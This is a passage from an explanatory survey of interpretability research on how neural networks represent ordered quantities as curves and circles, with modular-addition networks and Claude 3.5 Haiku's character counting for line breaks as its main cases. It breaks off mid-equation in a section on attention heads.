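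A simple model explains why. Suppose that each word i has a favourite time of year tᵢ and becomes more common near it, so that

P(i at time t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where g is a bump centred on zero. If words depend on one another only through the season, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence of two words depend only on the gap between their favourite times. That is the symmetry the theory needs. The leading eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so changing the 144 entries for the months hardly affects them. The circle belongs to the vocabulary as a whole, and deleting a few sentences about months wouldn't get rid of it.

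This account doesn't apply directly to character counts, because no word in the text means "42 characters into the line". The packing argument seems a more natural explanation for that curve.

### When a network has to share its dimensions

Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so an active feature adds a little to the apparent activity of others. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) show in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that this interference, usually considered noise, can help when features tend to occur together.

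Their network receives a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage, compresses it to m numbers and then reconstructs the list. With fᵢ equal to 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is absent, the reconstruction of word i is

|wᵢ|²·fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)·fⱼ + bᵢ,

with negative results set to zero. Here wᵢ is the direction for word i, bᵢ is a constant, and the sum over all other words j is the interference. If the directions for "December" and "Christmas" are similar, a passage with "December" in it raises the reconstruction of "Christmas", which is often correct. The code is also cheap. Giving every word a nearly independent direction requires a total squared length of about 10,000, whereas an ideal projection onto 1,000 shared dimensions requires only 1,000. A training penalty on large weights therefore favours sharing.

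In a test with 12 artificial features, correlated as if they sat around a ring, the arrangement depended on how many dimensions the network had. With fewer than six, the network placed the features in a circle. With between six and ten, it switched to pairs of opposite directions and used the cut-off at zero to remove the interference. With twelve, it gave each feature its own dimension, and the features no longer formed a circle.

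The months in real text behaved similarly. They formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions, and "Christmas" and "summer" were near the months they go with. With more dimensions, the months became independent, but the first ten Roman numerals still had an ordered structure.

The two statistical accounts differ on whether the circle depends on having a limited number of dimensions. The word embeddings of Karkada and colleagues keep the circle even with as many dimensions as words, because they are trained to reproduce the co-occurrence matrix itself. The network of Prieto and colleagues has to reconstruct individual words, and with enough dimensions it can do this without a circle. A language model predicts individual tokens but also has far more to represent than it has dimensions, so it isn't obvious which case it resembles more.

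### Distance along the curve

Neither account defines what the distance between two points on a curve means, and ringing makes it harder to define. In the five-dimensional example, January has a cosine similarity of −0.16 with May and 0.15 with July. By that measure alone, July is closer to January than May is, even though July is two months further away in the calendar.

Modell and colleagues propose measuring along the curve. They treat a feature as a set of values with a distance defined between them, such as hues around a colour wheel, and make two assumptions. The first is that values and directions correspond one to one and continuously, so that a small change in the value gives a small change in direction. An interval then becomes a curve with two ends, and a circle becomes a loop. The second is that for nearby values the cosine similarity depends only on the distance z between them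 and falls as z grows. For small z this means

cosine similarity ≈ 1 − c·z²

for some positive constant c.

The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, or about 2c·z² here. A small step z in the concept is therefore a step of √(2c)·z on the curve. Any path is a sum of small steps, so a path along the curve is √(2c) times as long as the matching path through the concept. Lengths along the curve therefore preserve the concept's distances up to a change of unit, even if the similarity between distant values rises and falls.

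To test this, Modell and colleagues used colours and calendar dates in an OpenAI embedding model and the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2. They estimated lengths along each curve by adding up short steps between nearby points. For dates, these lengths had a correlation of 0.97 with distance around the calendar, but the fit for colours was weak. The years were almost perfectly in order, but equal intervals didn't have equal lengths. A logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release, raised the correlation to 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

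The result for years deserves some caution because the researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed. They also reduced the embeddings for colours and dates to a few leading components to get a good fit, and they acknowledge that the discarded components often had clear structure. For the months, the more important problem is that the theory assumes continuity and so cannot establish it. The months have only twelve values, and the first assumption holds even if these are twelve separate points.

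### A circle without a computation

A circle alone is little evidence that a model uses it, as word embeddings show most clearly. Embeddings have no layers and don't answer questions about months, yet the months form a circle with the predicted ripples. A language model trained on the same text could learn the same circle without using it. The theory also gives no meaning to the parts of the curve between the points. Karkada and colleagues got a finer curve by treating each of the 365 dates as a single word, but each point on it still represented a separate word.

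The method of analysis can also produce part of the curve's shape. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (2008) analyses similar curves in a map that places members of the US House of Representatives by how similarly they voted, and mentions hundreds of other examples. Such curves tend to appear when data have an order but only the distances between near neighbours are reliable. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* describes a simple case in which every neuron has the same bump-shaped response at a slightly different time, and PCA produces a series of wave-like components even though the neurons encode one signal. Dyer and Kording (2023) warn in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* that patterns from such methods can mislead because they feel intuitive. PCA will tend to turn a family of overlapping bumps into a set of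 waves, regardless of how the model uses that family.

A periodic pattern may not hold information that a linear classifier can extract. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the vectors for the numbers 0 to 999 vary with each period. Every model they examined had peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10, and so did a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10, but a linear classifier did no better than chance at reading the last digit from its vectors. On the transformer's vectors, the classifier scored 85 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

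The peak shows only that the average vector differs between, say, numbers ending in 3 and numbers ending in 4. If the vectors within each group are widely scattered, the groups still overlap. Fu and colleagues proved that reading the digit in this way requires a peak, but that a peak of any size can be insufficient. In another experiment, they replaced every number in the transformer's training text with one drawn at random according to the overall frequencies. The peaks remained, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

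However, correlations in the data don't explain every orderly arrangement. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes geometric structure in models that memorized isolated facts with no statistical redundancy, even where a lookup table would have been as compact and easier to find. The paper leaves the reason open.

In other cases the task itself creates the structure. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the direction from one US city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so there were no correlations to copy, but the network's vectors for the cities contained a map. To test whether the network used the map, the researchers kept only the directions that encode the coordinates and replaced everything else with its average. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%. When they removed the coordinates and kept the rest,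 it fell to 22%.

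## Experiments on small models where many neurons reduce to one formula

Researchers have reduced several hundred neurons in one small network to a single formula. The network adds two numbers from 0 to 58 modulo 59, which means it subtracts 59 if the sum is 59 or more, so 40 and 30 give 11. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied this network, a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons that gets all 3,481 sums right.

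### The clock and the pizza

Such a network places every number on several circles, each with its own frequency. On the circle with frequency 12, each step from one number to the next covers 12/59 of a full turn, or about 73 degrees. If k is the angle of one step, the number a lies at the point (cos ka, sin ka).

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described a way to add on such a circle that is now known as the clock algorithm. The network multiplies the coordinates of the points for a and b, which rotates one point by the angle of the other and gives a point at the angle k(a + b). Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described the pizza algorithm, in which the network averages the two points. The average lies inside the circle, at an angle of either k(a + b)/2 or the exact opposite, and doubling either angle gives k(a + b).

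The network then gives every candidate answer c a score:

clock: cos(k(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

Both scores are highest for the right answer, but on a single circle the second-highest score is only 0.6% lower. The network adds the scores from several circles because a wrong answer that scores nearly as high on one circle usually scores much lower on another. The extra factor in the pizza score is the distance of the average from the centre. If a and b lie almost opposite each other, this distance is close to zero, so the circle contributes very little.

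Neither account explained how the neurons double the angle. According to Yip and colleagues, earlier researchers had treated the MLP as a black box, running it on every input to confirm that it doubles the angle.

### Five neurons and an integral

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron works almost entirely at one frequency, and that the network as a whole uses four: 12, 18, 21 and 22. A neuron also has an input phase φ, which sets where on the circle it is most active, and an output phase, which sets the answers whose scores it raises most. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase. Leaving aside the distance factor, a neuron with phase φ adds this amount to the score of c:

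ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part is largest when k(a + b) equals −2φ, and the second when kc equals −2φ. The neuron is therefore most active for the sums whose answers it favours most.

Each neuron is active over half the circle, so it is a much broader detector than the narrow features in a language model. It also raises the scores of many wrong answers. These contributions largely cancel across neurons with different phases, and if the phases cover the circle evenly, the sum over neurons approximates an integral:

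∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running once around the circle. To see why, let θ = φ + k(a + b)/2. The first part is then cos θ for θ between −90 and 90 degrees and zero elsewhere, and the second is cos(2θ − k(a + b − c)). Expanding the second part gives a sine term, which cancels because it has opposite signs on the two sides of zero, and a cosine term, which leaves cos(k(a + b − c)) multiplied by the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ. That integral is ⅔.

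Five neurons are enough to see the approximation at work. Suppose that they have frequency 12 and phases 72 degrees apart, and that a and b are both 0. Each neuron is a rectangle whose height is its contribution to the score. The table compares the right answer, 0, with the wrong answer 1:

| Phase | 0° | 72° | 144° | 216° | 288° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Height for c = 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
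| Height for c = 1 | 0.29 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Each rectangle is 72 degrees (1.26 radians) wide. Their total area is 0.63 for the right answer, compared with an exact integral of 0.67, and 0.18 for the wrong one, compared with 0.19. With five evenly spaced neurons, the error is at most about 0.07 for any inputs and candidate answer.

The trained network has far more rectangles. At frequency 12, the phases are about 3 degrees apart on average, which implies roughly 116 neurons. The gaps are uneven, and the rectangles differ in width. When Yip and colleagues tested every input, the error was 3% to 5% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency.

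The neurons in this trained model form a heuristic ensemble that is also a parameterized rule. Each neuron applies its own small rule, and these rules differ only in frequency, phase and weight. The individual phases hardly matter as long as together they cover the circle.

Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random starting weights and training examples. In 100 of them, the input and output frequencies matched for every neuron. Of those 100, 78 clearly showed the doubling of phase at every frequency, and 54 had roughly even phases.

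### The cost of a proof

A formula can look short because a researcher has left out whatever doesn't fit. To guard against this, Yip and colleagues used a measure of compression from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. The researcher uses the explanation to prove a limit on how badly the model can perform, and counts the computation the proof takes. Running the model on every input gives an exact result and requires no understanding. By this measure, an explanation is shorter if it leads to a useful limit with less computation. In the proof, the researcher has to assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover.

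Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 17 million possible inputs. The models have one attention head and no MLP, and they work by attending most to the largest number and copying it. The more of this explanation a proof used, the less computation it needed:

| What the proof uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
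|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it tries every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Attention and copying are separate, so inputs with at most three different numbers suffice | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also, attention depends mainly on the size of the number attended to | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The third takes 16 times less computation than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker. The models are equally accurate in every row, so the gap between a model's accuracy and its guarantee measures how much of that accuracy the explanation does not account for.

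The measure is strict enough that a mostly correct explanation can fail it. For example, Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices by a single direction each. The errors were small, but without multiplying out the matrices, nobody could show that they don't reinforce one another. The guarantee therefore had to allow for a worst case orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made it worthless.

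A strict measure can also help researchers find networks that their explanation doesn't fit. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the measure to 100 networks that learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The guaranteed accuracy was close to 100% for about half of them and zero for the rest. The researchers inspected the networks with a guarantee of zero and found that many did not work as the explanation described.

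For modular addition, Yip and colleagues limited the gap between the rectangles and the curve. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so at a distance x from a neuron's phase, the curve can differ from the top of the rectangle by at most 2x. They added up these differences, plus an allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases, to limit the total error. The calculation doesn't involve a, b or c, so one pass through the neurons covers every input.

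The resulting limits were 0.70 of the typical size of the integral for frequency 12 and between 0.48 and 0.54 for the other three. A limit of 1 would be useless, because assuming that the sum is zero does as well. The explanation therefore passes the test, but the limits are more than ten times the actual errors of 0.03 to 0.05. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to an incomplete understanding of the approximation. The errors partly cancel where the rectangles overlap in one place and leave a gap next to it, but the researchers had no computationally efficient way to account for this.

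The limits also cover only part of the network. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the proof covers only the second term. It also leaves out some smaller contributions, such as those that bypass the MLP. The proof therefore supports the integral as an account of what the neurons do, but unlike the proofs of Gross and colleagues, it guarantees nothing about how many sums the network gets right.

### Rebuilding a network from its formula

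In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later tested the formula by training a similar network on addition modulo 23 and then replacing the ReLU in its neurons with other functions, without further training. The network still got every sum right with |x|, x² or x⁴, but its accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance, with x or x³.

The doubled phase explains this result. Two neurons whose input phases are 180 degrees apart have equal and opposite inputs, but their output phases differ by a full turn, so they favour the same answers. They cancel if the function gives opposite values for opposite inputs, as x and x³ do, and reinforce each other if it gives equal values, as x² does. There would be no reason to expect this pattern from a list of 512 unrelated rules.

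Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, went further and replaced all the weights in a 256-neuron network that added modulo 97. Swaroop reduced each neuron to one frequency and three phases (one for each input and one for the output) and rebuilt its weights as ideal waves. This replaced 74,496 weights with 1,024 numbers, and accuracy stayed at about 99.9%. Square waves, which jump between two values, worked best for the inputs, whereas other researchers had found smooth cosines. So the details of the formula depend on the type of network and how it was trained.

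One of Swaroop's results shows that a successful rebuild doesn't guarantee that the formula describes the network's behaviour. When 30% of the training answers were wrong, the trained network got only 0.4% of new sums right, but the version rebuilt from its frequencies and phases got 95.8%. Random weights put through the same procedure gave chance accuracy, so the network had learned the right phases. Yet the formula describes this network's behaviour very badly, because it gives the right answer to almost all the sums the network gets wrong. A proof in the style of Gross and colleagues would reveal the mismatch, since it has to account for the difference between the ideal weights and the real ones.

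Studying neurons as a family has also made the distinction between the clock and the pizza less clear. Yip and colleagues found that the clock formula explained 98% of the variation in their pizza network's final scores, while the pizza formula explained 86%. The clock formula fits better because most neurons have a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which supports the right answer where the pizza score is weak. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed all the neurons of one frequency together, including those in the networks that Zhong and colleagues had used as examples of the two algorithms. In both networks, the inputs to the neurons formed nearly the same flat disc, which is the shape the pizza algorithm predicts. They concluded that the clock doesn't arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal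 Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) likewise finds a single algorithm behind both.

### One curve with two uses

In modular addition, one formula describes what the neurons do with each circle. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a small model that uses different parts of a curve for different purposes (*On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*). The model reads a list of numbers between 1 and 1,000 and, after each one, outputs the largest so far. It learns a 128-dimensional vector for each number. A single attention step compares the current number's vector with those of all the numbers so far, and a final layer converts what it retrieves into an answer. The model is correct more than 99.9% of the time.

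The vectors must let the model find the largest number and identify which number it is. Hindupur and colleagues proved that the most economical arrangement for finding the largest number is a single ray from the origin, with larger numbers further out. With this arrangement alone, the model's final layer can't identify the number, because lengthening a vector multiplies every answer's score by the same factor, so the same answer would score highest for every number.

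The trained vectors lie on a curve stretched along one direction. That direction accounts for 70% of their variation, and the numbers fall along it in almost perfect order. The curve bends in the other directions, and the final layer uses this bend to tell the numbers apart. The task doesn't require a curve, since a straight line that misses the origin would also allow both operations.

To test whether the two parts have different functions, Hindupur and colleagues replaced one part of a number's vector with the same part from a larger number. Suppose the list is 1, 400, 250, 450, 300, and the correct outputs are 1, 400, 400, 450, 450. Replacing only the order component of 400 with that of 600 should make the model rank 400 above 450 and keep outputting 400 to the end of the list. Replacing everything except the order component should make the model output 600 until it reaches 450, then output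 450.

The results mostly followed this pattern. Replacing the order component kept the altered number in the lead at 40% of the positions where another number would otherwise have overtaken it, and changed its identity at under 1%. Replacing the rest of the vector changed the identity at 92% of positions and the order at under 3%. Replacing the whole vector almost always changed both.

The 40% is low mainly because the competing numbers were often close together. The altered number usually received the most attention, but not by enough to determine the output. The result was clearer in a second experiment, where a number 10 below the current maximum received the order component of a larger number. The model then output the lower number in 87% of cases. Changes along other directions had no such effect, but they were also much smaller, so this comparison doesn't fully separate the effect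 of a change's direction from the effect of its size.

These results limit how far one rule can describe a whole curve. Rotating the months moves a point along the circle and changes all its properties together. Here, a number's representation with an order component taken from another number lies off the curve and corresponds to no number, yet the model compares it as if it were large and reads it out as if it were small. One variable still specifies where each number lies on the curve, but describing what the model does takes two rules, neither of which depends on the whole curve.

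The experiment also shows that a direction that predicts a number accurately may not be the one the model uses to compare numbers. A linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to predict the number from its vector, reached an R² of 0.98, but its direction was about 78 degrees from the order direction, which controls comparison.

It isn't clear how common this split is. Hindupur and colleagues fixed much of the model's attention step in advance. When they based attention on the distance between vectors instead, the order direction disappeared and the model still reached 96% accuracy. But Gross and colleagues trained transformers that learned their own attention weights for a similar task, and a single direction for size dominated those too.

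### When a counting curve begins to matter

A network can form useful structure long before it performs well. Swaroop also rebuilt networks at the point where they had memorized their training sums but got essentially no new ones right, and the rebuilt versions scored about 85%. He and his colleagues report that, as training continues, a penalty on large weights gradually removes the leftover waves from each neuron until one frequency remains, and accuracy on new sums rises.

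Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, studies a small transformer trained to predict line breaks in artificial text with a fixed line width. The model's curve for counting characters emerged fairly suddenly, at about the same time as the model began to predict line breaks accurately, so the curve seems to become useful as it forms. Starting with smaller random weights made the transition slower. Chaudhari also found signs that training had been stuck near a saddle point, a nearly flat region where progress stalls until the weights move in a direction that reduces the loss.

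Chaudhari then tested, at different stages of training, the effect of removing the directions that contain the character count. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, the same removal increasingly worsened the model's predictions and made it less likely to predict a line break. The early result is partly expected, because the removal can't impair line-break prediction before the model has learned it.

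Researchers can also train a model directly towards a curve. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes a helix-like curve for character count in Llama-3.1-8B, a much larger model. Fine-tuning on the shape itself brought the curve closer to the target helix (R² of 0.93) than fine-tuning on line breaks did.

Removing the count altogether shows that Chaudhari's model depends on it, but not that the model uses the whole curve. When every line has the same width, a single threshold would be enough to detect when the count gets close to that fixed value. If the width varies from one text to another, the model has to compare the count with the width.

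## Case study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents its place in a line

Emails, scanned articles, computer code and court rulings often have lines of limited length, and the limit differs between documents. In a paper Anthropic first published in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where such lines will end.

### A line seen only as tokens

One prompt in the case study has lines of at most 50 characters and stops after "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. A space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a newline first. In a second version, the atomic number is 50, and "tin" fits because it brings the line only to 46.

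A reader can see that the line is nearly full, but Haiku receives only token numbers, which don't indicate how long the tokens are. To predict the line break, it has to learn the length of each token, add up the lengths since the last newline, infer the line's length limit from earlier lines, and compare the room left with the length of the next word. The running total is the character count, which includes the current token, so it is 42 at "called".

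To separate the count from the width, the researchers removed the newlines from varied prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. Haiku adapted to all of them and by the third line predicted newlines in the right places with high probability. A count of 42 occurs near the end of 45-character lines and early in 150-character lines, so averaging over all the text mostly removes the effect of how much room is left. This works less well for the highest counts, since only the 150-character lines reach 148.

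### Ten features for 150 counts

The researchers first tried to find the count without a feature dictionary and made little progress. In hindsight, they had been looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width. They then used a crosscoder with ten million features and traced which of them contributed to the newline after "called". Two early features stood out. One seemed to be active from about 35 to 55 characters and the other from about 45 to 65. (The ranges are approximate, as both were active at 42.)

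To find the rest of the family, the researchers averaged every feature's activity at each character count and found ten features whose average varied strongly and smoothly. They had not been able to identify these features just by reading the passages that activated them, because dozens of features seemed vaguely related to newlines. The features' roles became clear only when the researchers plotted their tuning curves on rewrapped text.

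The ten tuning curves are overlapping bumps that together cover the line, much as the firing fields of place cells cover a room. The curves widen as the count grows, as they do for number-tuned cells. At most counts two features are active, and the count can be read from their relative strength, as with the month detectors.

The researchers then tested how much of the model's information about the count these features capture. They averaged the residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 vectors. When they rebuilt the activity at each token from the ten features alone and averaged it the same way, the results closely followed the original averages. Between two features, the rebuilt vector is mostly the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the feature's activity. The activities follow a rough sine pattern, so this sum bends outwards along an arc. It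 would follow a straight line if one activity fell and the other rose at a constant rate. The rebuilt curve has slight kinks near the features' directions, but two or three active features are enough to approximate every point on the original curve.

Gurnee and colleagues described the same 150 averages nearly as well with a general formula made of sine and cosine waves. The waves explained at most 10% less of the variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible. Part of the shortfall arises because the waves treat every stretch of the line alike and so ignore the widening.

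### What the accuracy figures mean

Six principal components account for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages form a twisting curve resembling a helix in the first three components and a more complicated twist in the next three. The 95% refers only to differences between the averages, since averaging removes most of what the model represents about topic, grammar and everything else. Six components are more than a straight line would need but far fewer than 150 unrelated vectors would need, which fits the packing argument.

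A linear probe can predict the count accurately even if the counts lie on a curve. A weighted sum of the residual stream's values after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, which means that it accounts for 98.5% of the variation in counts. If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, the typical error would be 5.3 characters. This accuracy doesn't show that the counts lie on a straight line. The height of a step on a spiral staircase gives its number even though the stairs turn, and a linear probe can similarly pick up the steady rise of a curve without detecting its bends.

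The researchers also trained a classifier with a separate probe for each of the 150 counts. Its typical error was 5 characters, about the length of one token. They attribute this error to noise in the model's own count, which would fit the wide tuning curves. Probes distinguish neighbouring counts more sharply with each successive early layer, so the model apparently refines its first estimate.

The evidence so far firmly supports arrangement, but continuity is harder to establish, because a smooth curve of averages need not describe any individual token. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) gives this warning about its own search for similar curves in open models. Suppose Haiku had only ten separate states, each covering 15 counts. Near a boundary, some tokens with a given count would be in one state and some in the next, so the averages would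 move gradually between the two states as the mixture changed. The probe results wouldn't rule this out either, because the best possible guess from ten such states has a typical error of 4.3 characters, slightly lower than the classifier's.

The features provide better evidence because they can be examined one token at a time. At "called", two neighbouring features were active together, and several counting features were often active at different strengths. Ten separate states would more naturally produce one active feature, or the same fixed combination each time. Most counts also fall between the centres of two features, so in-between activity occurs on real input, which is the first of Gupta and colleagues' conditions for continuity. Testing their second condition, that this activity has the right effect on later behaviour, requires an intervention.

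### Removing the count and replacing it

In the first intervention, Gurnee and colleagues set the activity along the leading components of the 150 averages to zero at one early layer. They then measured the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the token that came next. The loss rose substantially only where the next token was a newline.

For comparison, the researchers removed the same number of random directions, but this is a weak control because a few random directions out of thousands contain very little activity. The difference between the effect on newlines and the effect on other tokens is more informative, since general damage to the model would also have affected other predictions. Other features might share the same directions, but the researchers consider this less likely here because the count is active on so many tokens.

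As in Chaudhari's experiment, removing these directions shows that the model depends on them to predict newlines, but not that it uses the whole curve.

The second intervention replaces the count with a different one. In the aluminum prompt, the researchers changed the activity at "called" to

new activity = old activity − average for 42 + average for c,

and repeated this for many values of c. They made the change in three successive early layers. They also changed the preceding word, "also", to a count six lower than c, so that the two words would agree. This altered whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six main dimensions was enough.

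At a count of 42, the 50-character line has room for eight more characters, but a space, "aluminum" and a full stop need ten. The model should therefore stop predicting a newline if the substituted count is 40 or lower. This test is stronger evidence that the model uses the count than the removal is, because it changes the count to a specific value and leaves most other information in place. It also helps test whether the curve is continuous, since many of the substituted counts lie between the centres of two features.

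However, this prompt tests something close to a yes-or-no decision. Counts of 20 and 25 both leave plenty of room, so the model should behave the same way whether or not it distinguishes them. The test can reveal how precisely the model tracks the count only near the point where the word just fits. The substitution also moves the activity directly from one average to another, so it shows that later layers read the count from these dimensions, but not that they use the curve's shape to compare the count with the width.

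The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that the nearest point on the curve is the model's estimate of the count and the size of the activity in the six dimensions is its confidence. These correspond to the angle and intensity in the months example. They leave open the question of how the model handles uncertainty in its count.

### Whether ten is a natural number of features

The ten features may be only one of many ways to divide the curve, but Gurnee and colleagues found features with very similar tuning curves, including the gradual widening, in crosscoders of three sizes. They call this division "in some sense canonical" and suggest that the start of the line, where the count must begin near zero, gives the features a natural anchor. The similarity across sizes is also evidence that a larger dictionary doesn't simply cut the curve into smaller pieces. But all three were crosscoders,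 so another method might divide the curve in different places.

Some features also differ in how their activity depends on line width. Three are active over roughly the same range, from 20 to 45 characters, but one is active at every width, another is more active in long lines, and the third is more active close to the limit. The third is therefore more active at a count of 40 in a 45-character line than in a 150-character line. A position on a curve of character counts can't describe this difference, which depends on line width as well as count. Averaging tuning curves over all widths hides it.

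The count of ten also depends on how smooth and variable the researchers required a tuning curve to be, much as the number of border cells counted in a brain depends on the cut-off. The overlapping, widening bumps appear to be a stable result, unlike the exact membership of the family.

### The search for the curve in open models

Haiku's weights are private, so other researchers have had to look for the curve in models they can download. Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and tested several families of models, including Pythia, which was built for research, and Alibaba's Qwen. For each model they found the layer where a linear probe predicted the count best, and then ran PCA on the averages at that layer. (In the names, "m" and "B" stand for millions and billions of parameters.)

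| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in three components | Newline accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.87 | 94% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95% | 62.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97% | not given |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.74 | 95% | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.72 | 97% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.49 | 98% | 64–75% across the family |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 79% | 12–20% across the family |

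Models with accurate probes had smooth, ordered curves, while GPT-2's was much less coherent. Size doesn't explain GPT-2's poor results, because even its largest version did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the models differ because some saw more formatted text in training than others.

The table also shows that a probe reveals little about how well a model uses the count. The count is about equally easy to read from the two Pythia models, but the larger one places newlines correctly nearly twice as often. The probe does poorly on Gemma-3-4B, although the Gemma family is among the best at the task.

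Sinii and Balagansky also found bump-shaped features in existing SAEs for Llama, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. Among the 20 features in each model that varied most with position, the peaks covered almost the whole line. Automatically generated descriptions of these features often missed their connection to position. For Llama and Gemma 2, the curve nearly coincided with its projection onto the directions of the selected features. This is a weaker test than the reconstruction in Haiku, because a projection uses the best-fitting combination of the directions, while a reconstruction is limited to the features' actual activity.

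In the open models, the count was never clearest in the first two layers, whereas in Haiku a probe was already very accurate after layer 1. Three components were also enough in most of the open models, and the next three showed a less consistent pattern than in Haiku. Haiku may keep a finer count, since the packing argument implies that finer distinctions need more dimensions. But the text also differed. Every line in the open models' text had the same limit, so the number of characters used and the number remaining always added up to 150, and a curve for one was also a curve for the other. Haiku's text had 28 different widths, which mostly avoided this problem.

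Using a single width also makes the helix hard to interpret. Sinii and Balagansky found that it makes one full turn in about 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, which is close to the 150 characters in a line. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* reports the same period for Llama-3.1-8B, from text of the same width. In that study, an ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation among individual tokens with counts from 20 to 150, so the curve isn't only a product of averaging. Extending the range to 300 lowered the figure to 18% because the curve doesn't turn a second time, whereas a Fourier feature with a period of 155 would.

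In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a series of random strings of equal length. Inside three attention heads, position in the current string followed a curve with the same ringing as Haiku's. This suggests that models use such curves for more than line breaks, though two of the three researchers had also worked on the Haiku study.

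The strongest causal evidence from an open model comes from *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, which measures how many characters the model's first predicted newline is from the line limit. Removing the top three components of the averages at layer 5 raised this error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters on 150-character lines. Removing three random directions made no difference.

The study also fitted three other directions, one to the count itself and two to the sine and cosine of its position on the helix. Activity in these directions also forms a helix, but removing them had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters. Fine-tuning the model until the helix was cleaner reduced the average error over all widths from 13.5 to 7.3, but copying the cleaner helix alone into the original model reduced it only to 12.9. Activity in two sets of directions can therefore form much the same curve even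 though the model depends heavily on only one set.

The helical shape also didn't matter much in training. Fine-tuning the model to encode the count as a plain number along one direction reduced the error to 7.9, almost as much as training towards the helix did. Training towards a perfect helix in the three components whose removal had hurt performance so much left the error at 13.2.

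## Case study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

The substitution experiment showed that later layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku use the character count, but it did not show how they compare the count with the width of the line. At "called" in the aluminum prompt, the model has to work out from a width of 50 and a count of 42 that eight characters remain, and then compare eight with the ten it needs.

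Gurnee and colleagues first traced these steps with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features raise or lower one another's activity on a single prompt. Features for the width and the count activate features for the number of characters remaining. Together with a feature for the planned word "aluminum", these activate a late feature that makes a newline more likely. The researchers then examined the attention heads involved to see whether the same steps work at other widths.

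### Lining up the count with the width

Haiku represents the width of a line on the newline token at its end. A family of features there covers the possible widths, much as the ten counting features cover the counts. To compare the width with the count at "called", an attention head has to attend back to a newline.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe a way to explain why a head attends where it does. The head's score for a pair of tokens is

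score = (W_Q·x) · (W_K·y),

where x is the residual stream at the current token, y is the residual stream at the earlier one, and W_Q and W_K are the head's fixed query and key matrices. If x is a sum of features with activities aᵢ, and y a sum of features with activities bⱼ, multiplying out gives

score = Σ aᵢ · bⱼ · Tᵢⱼ,

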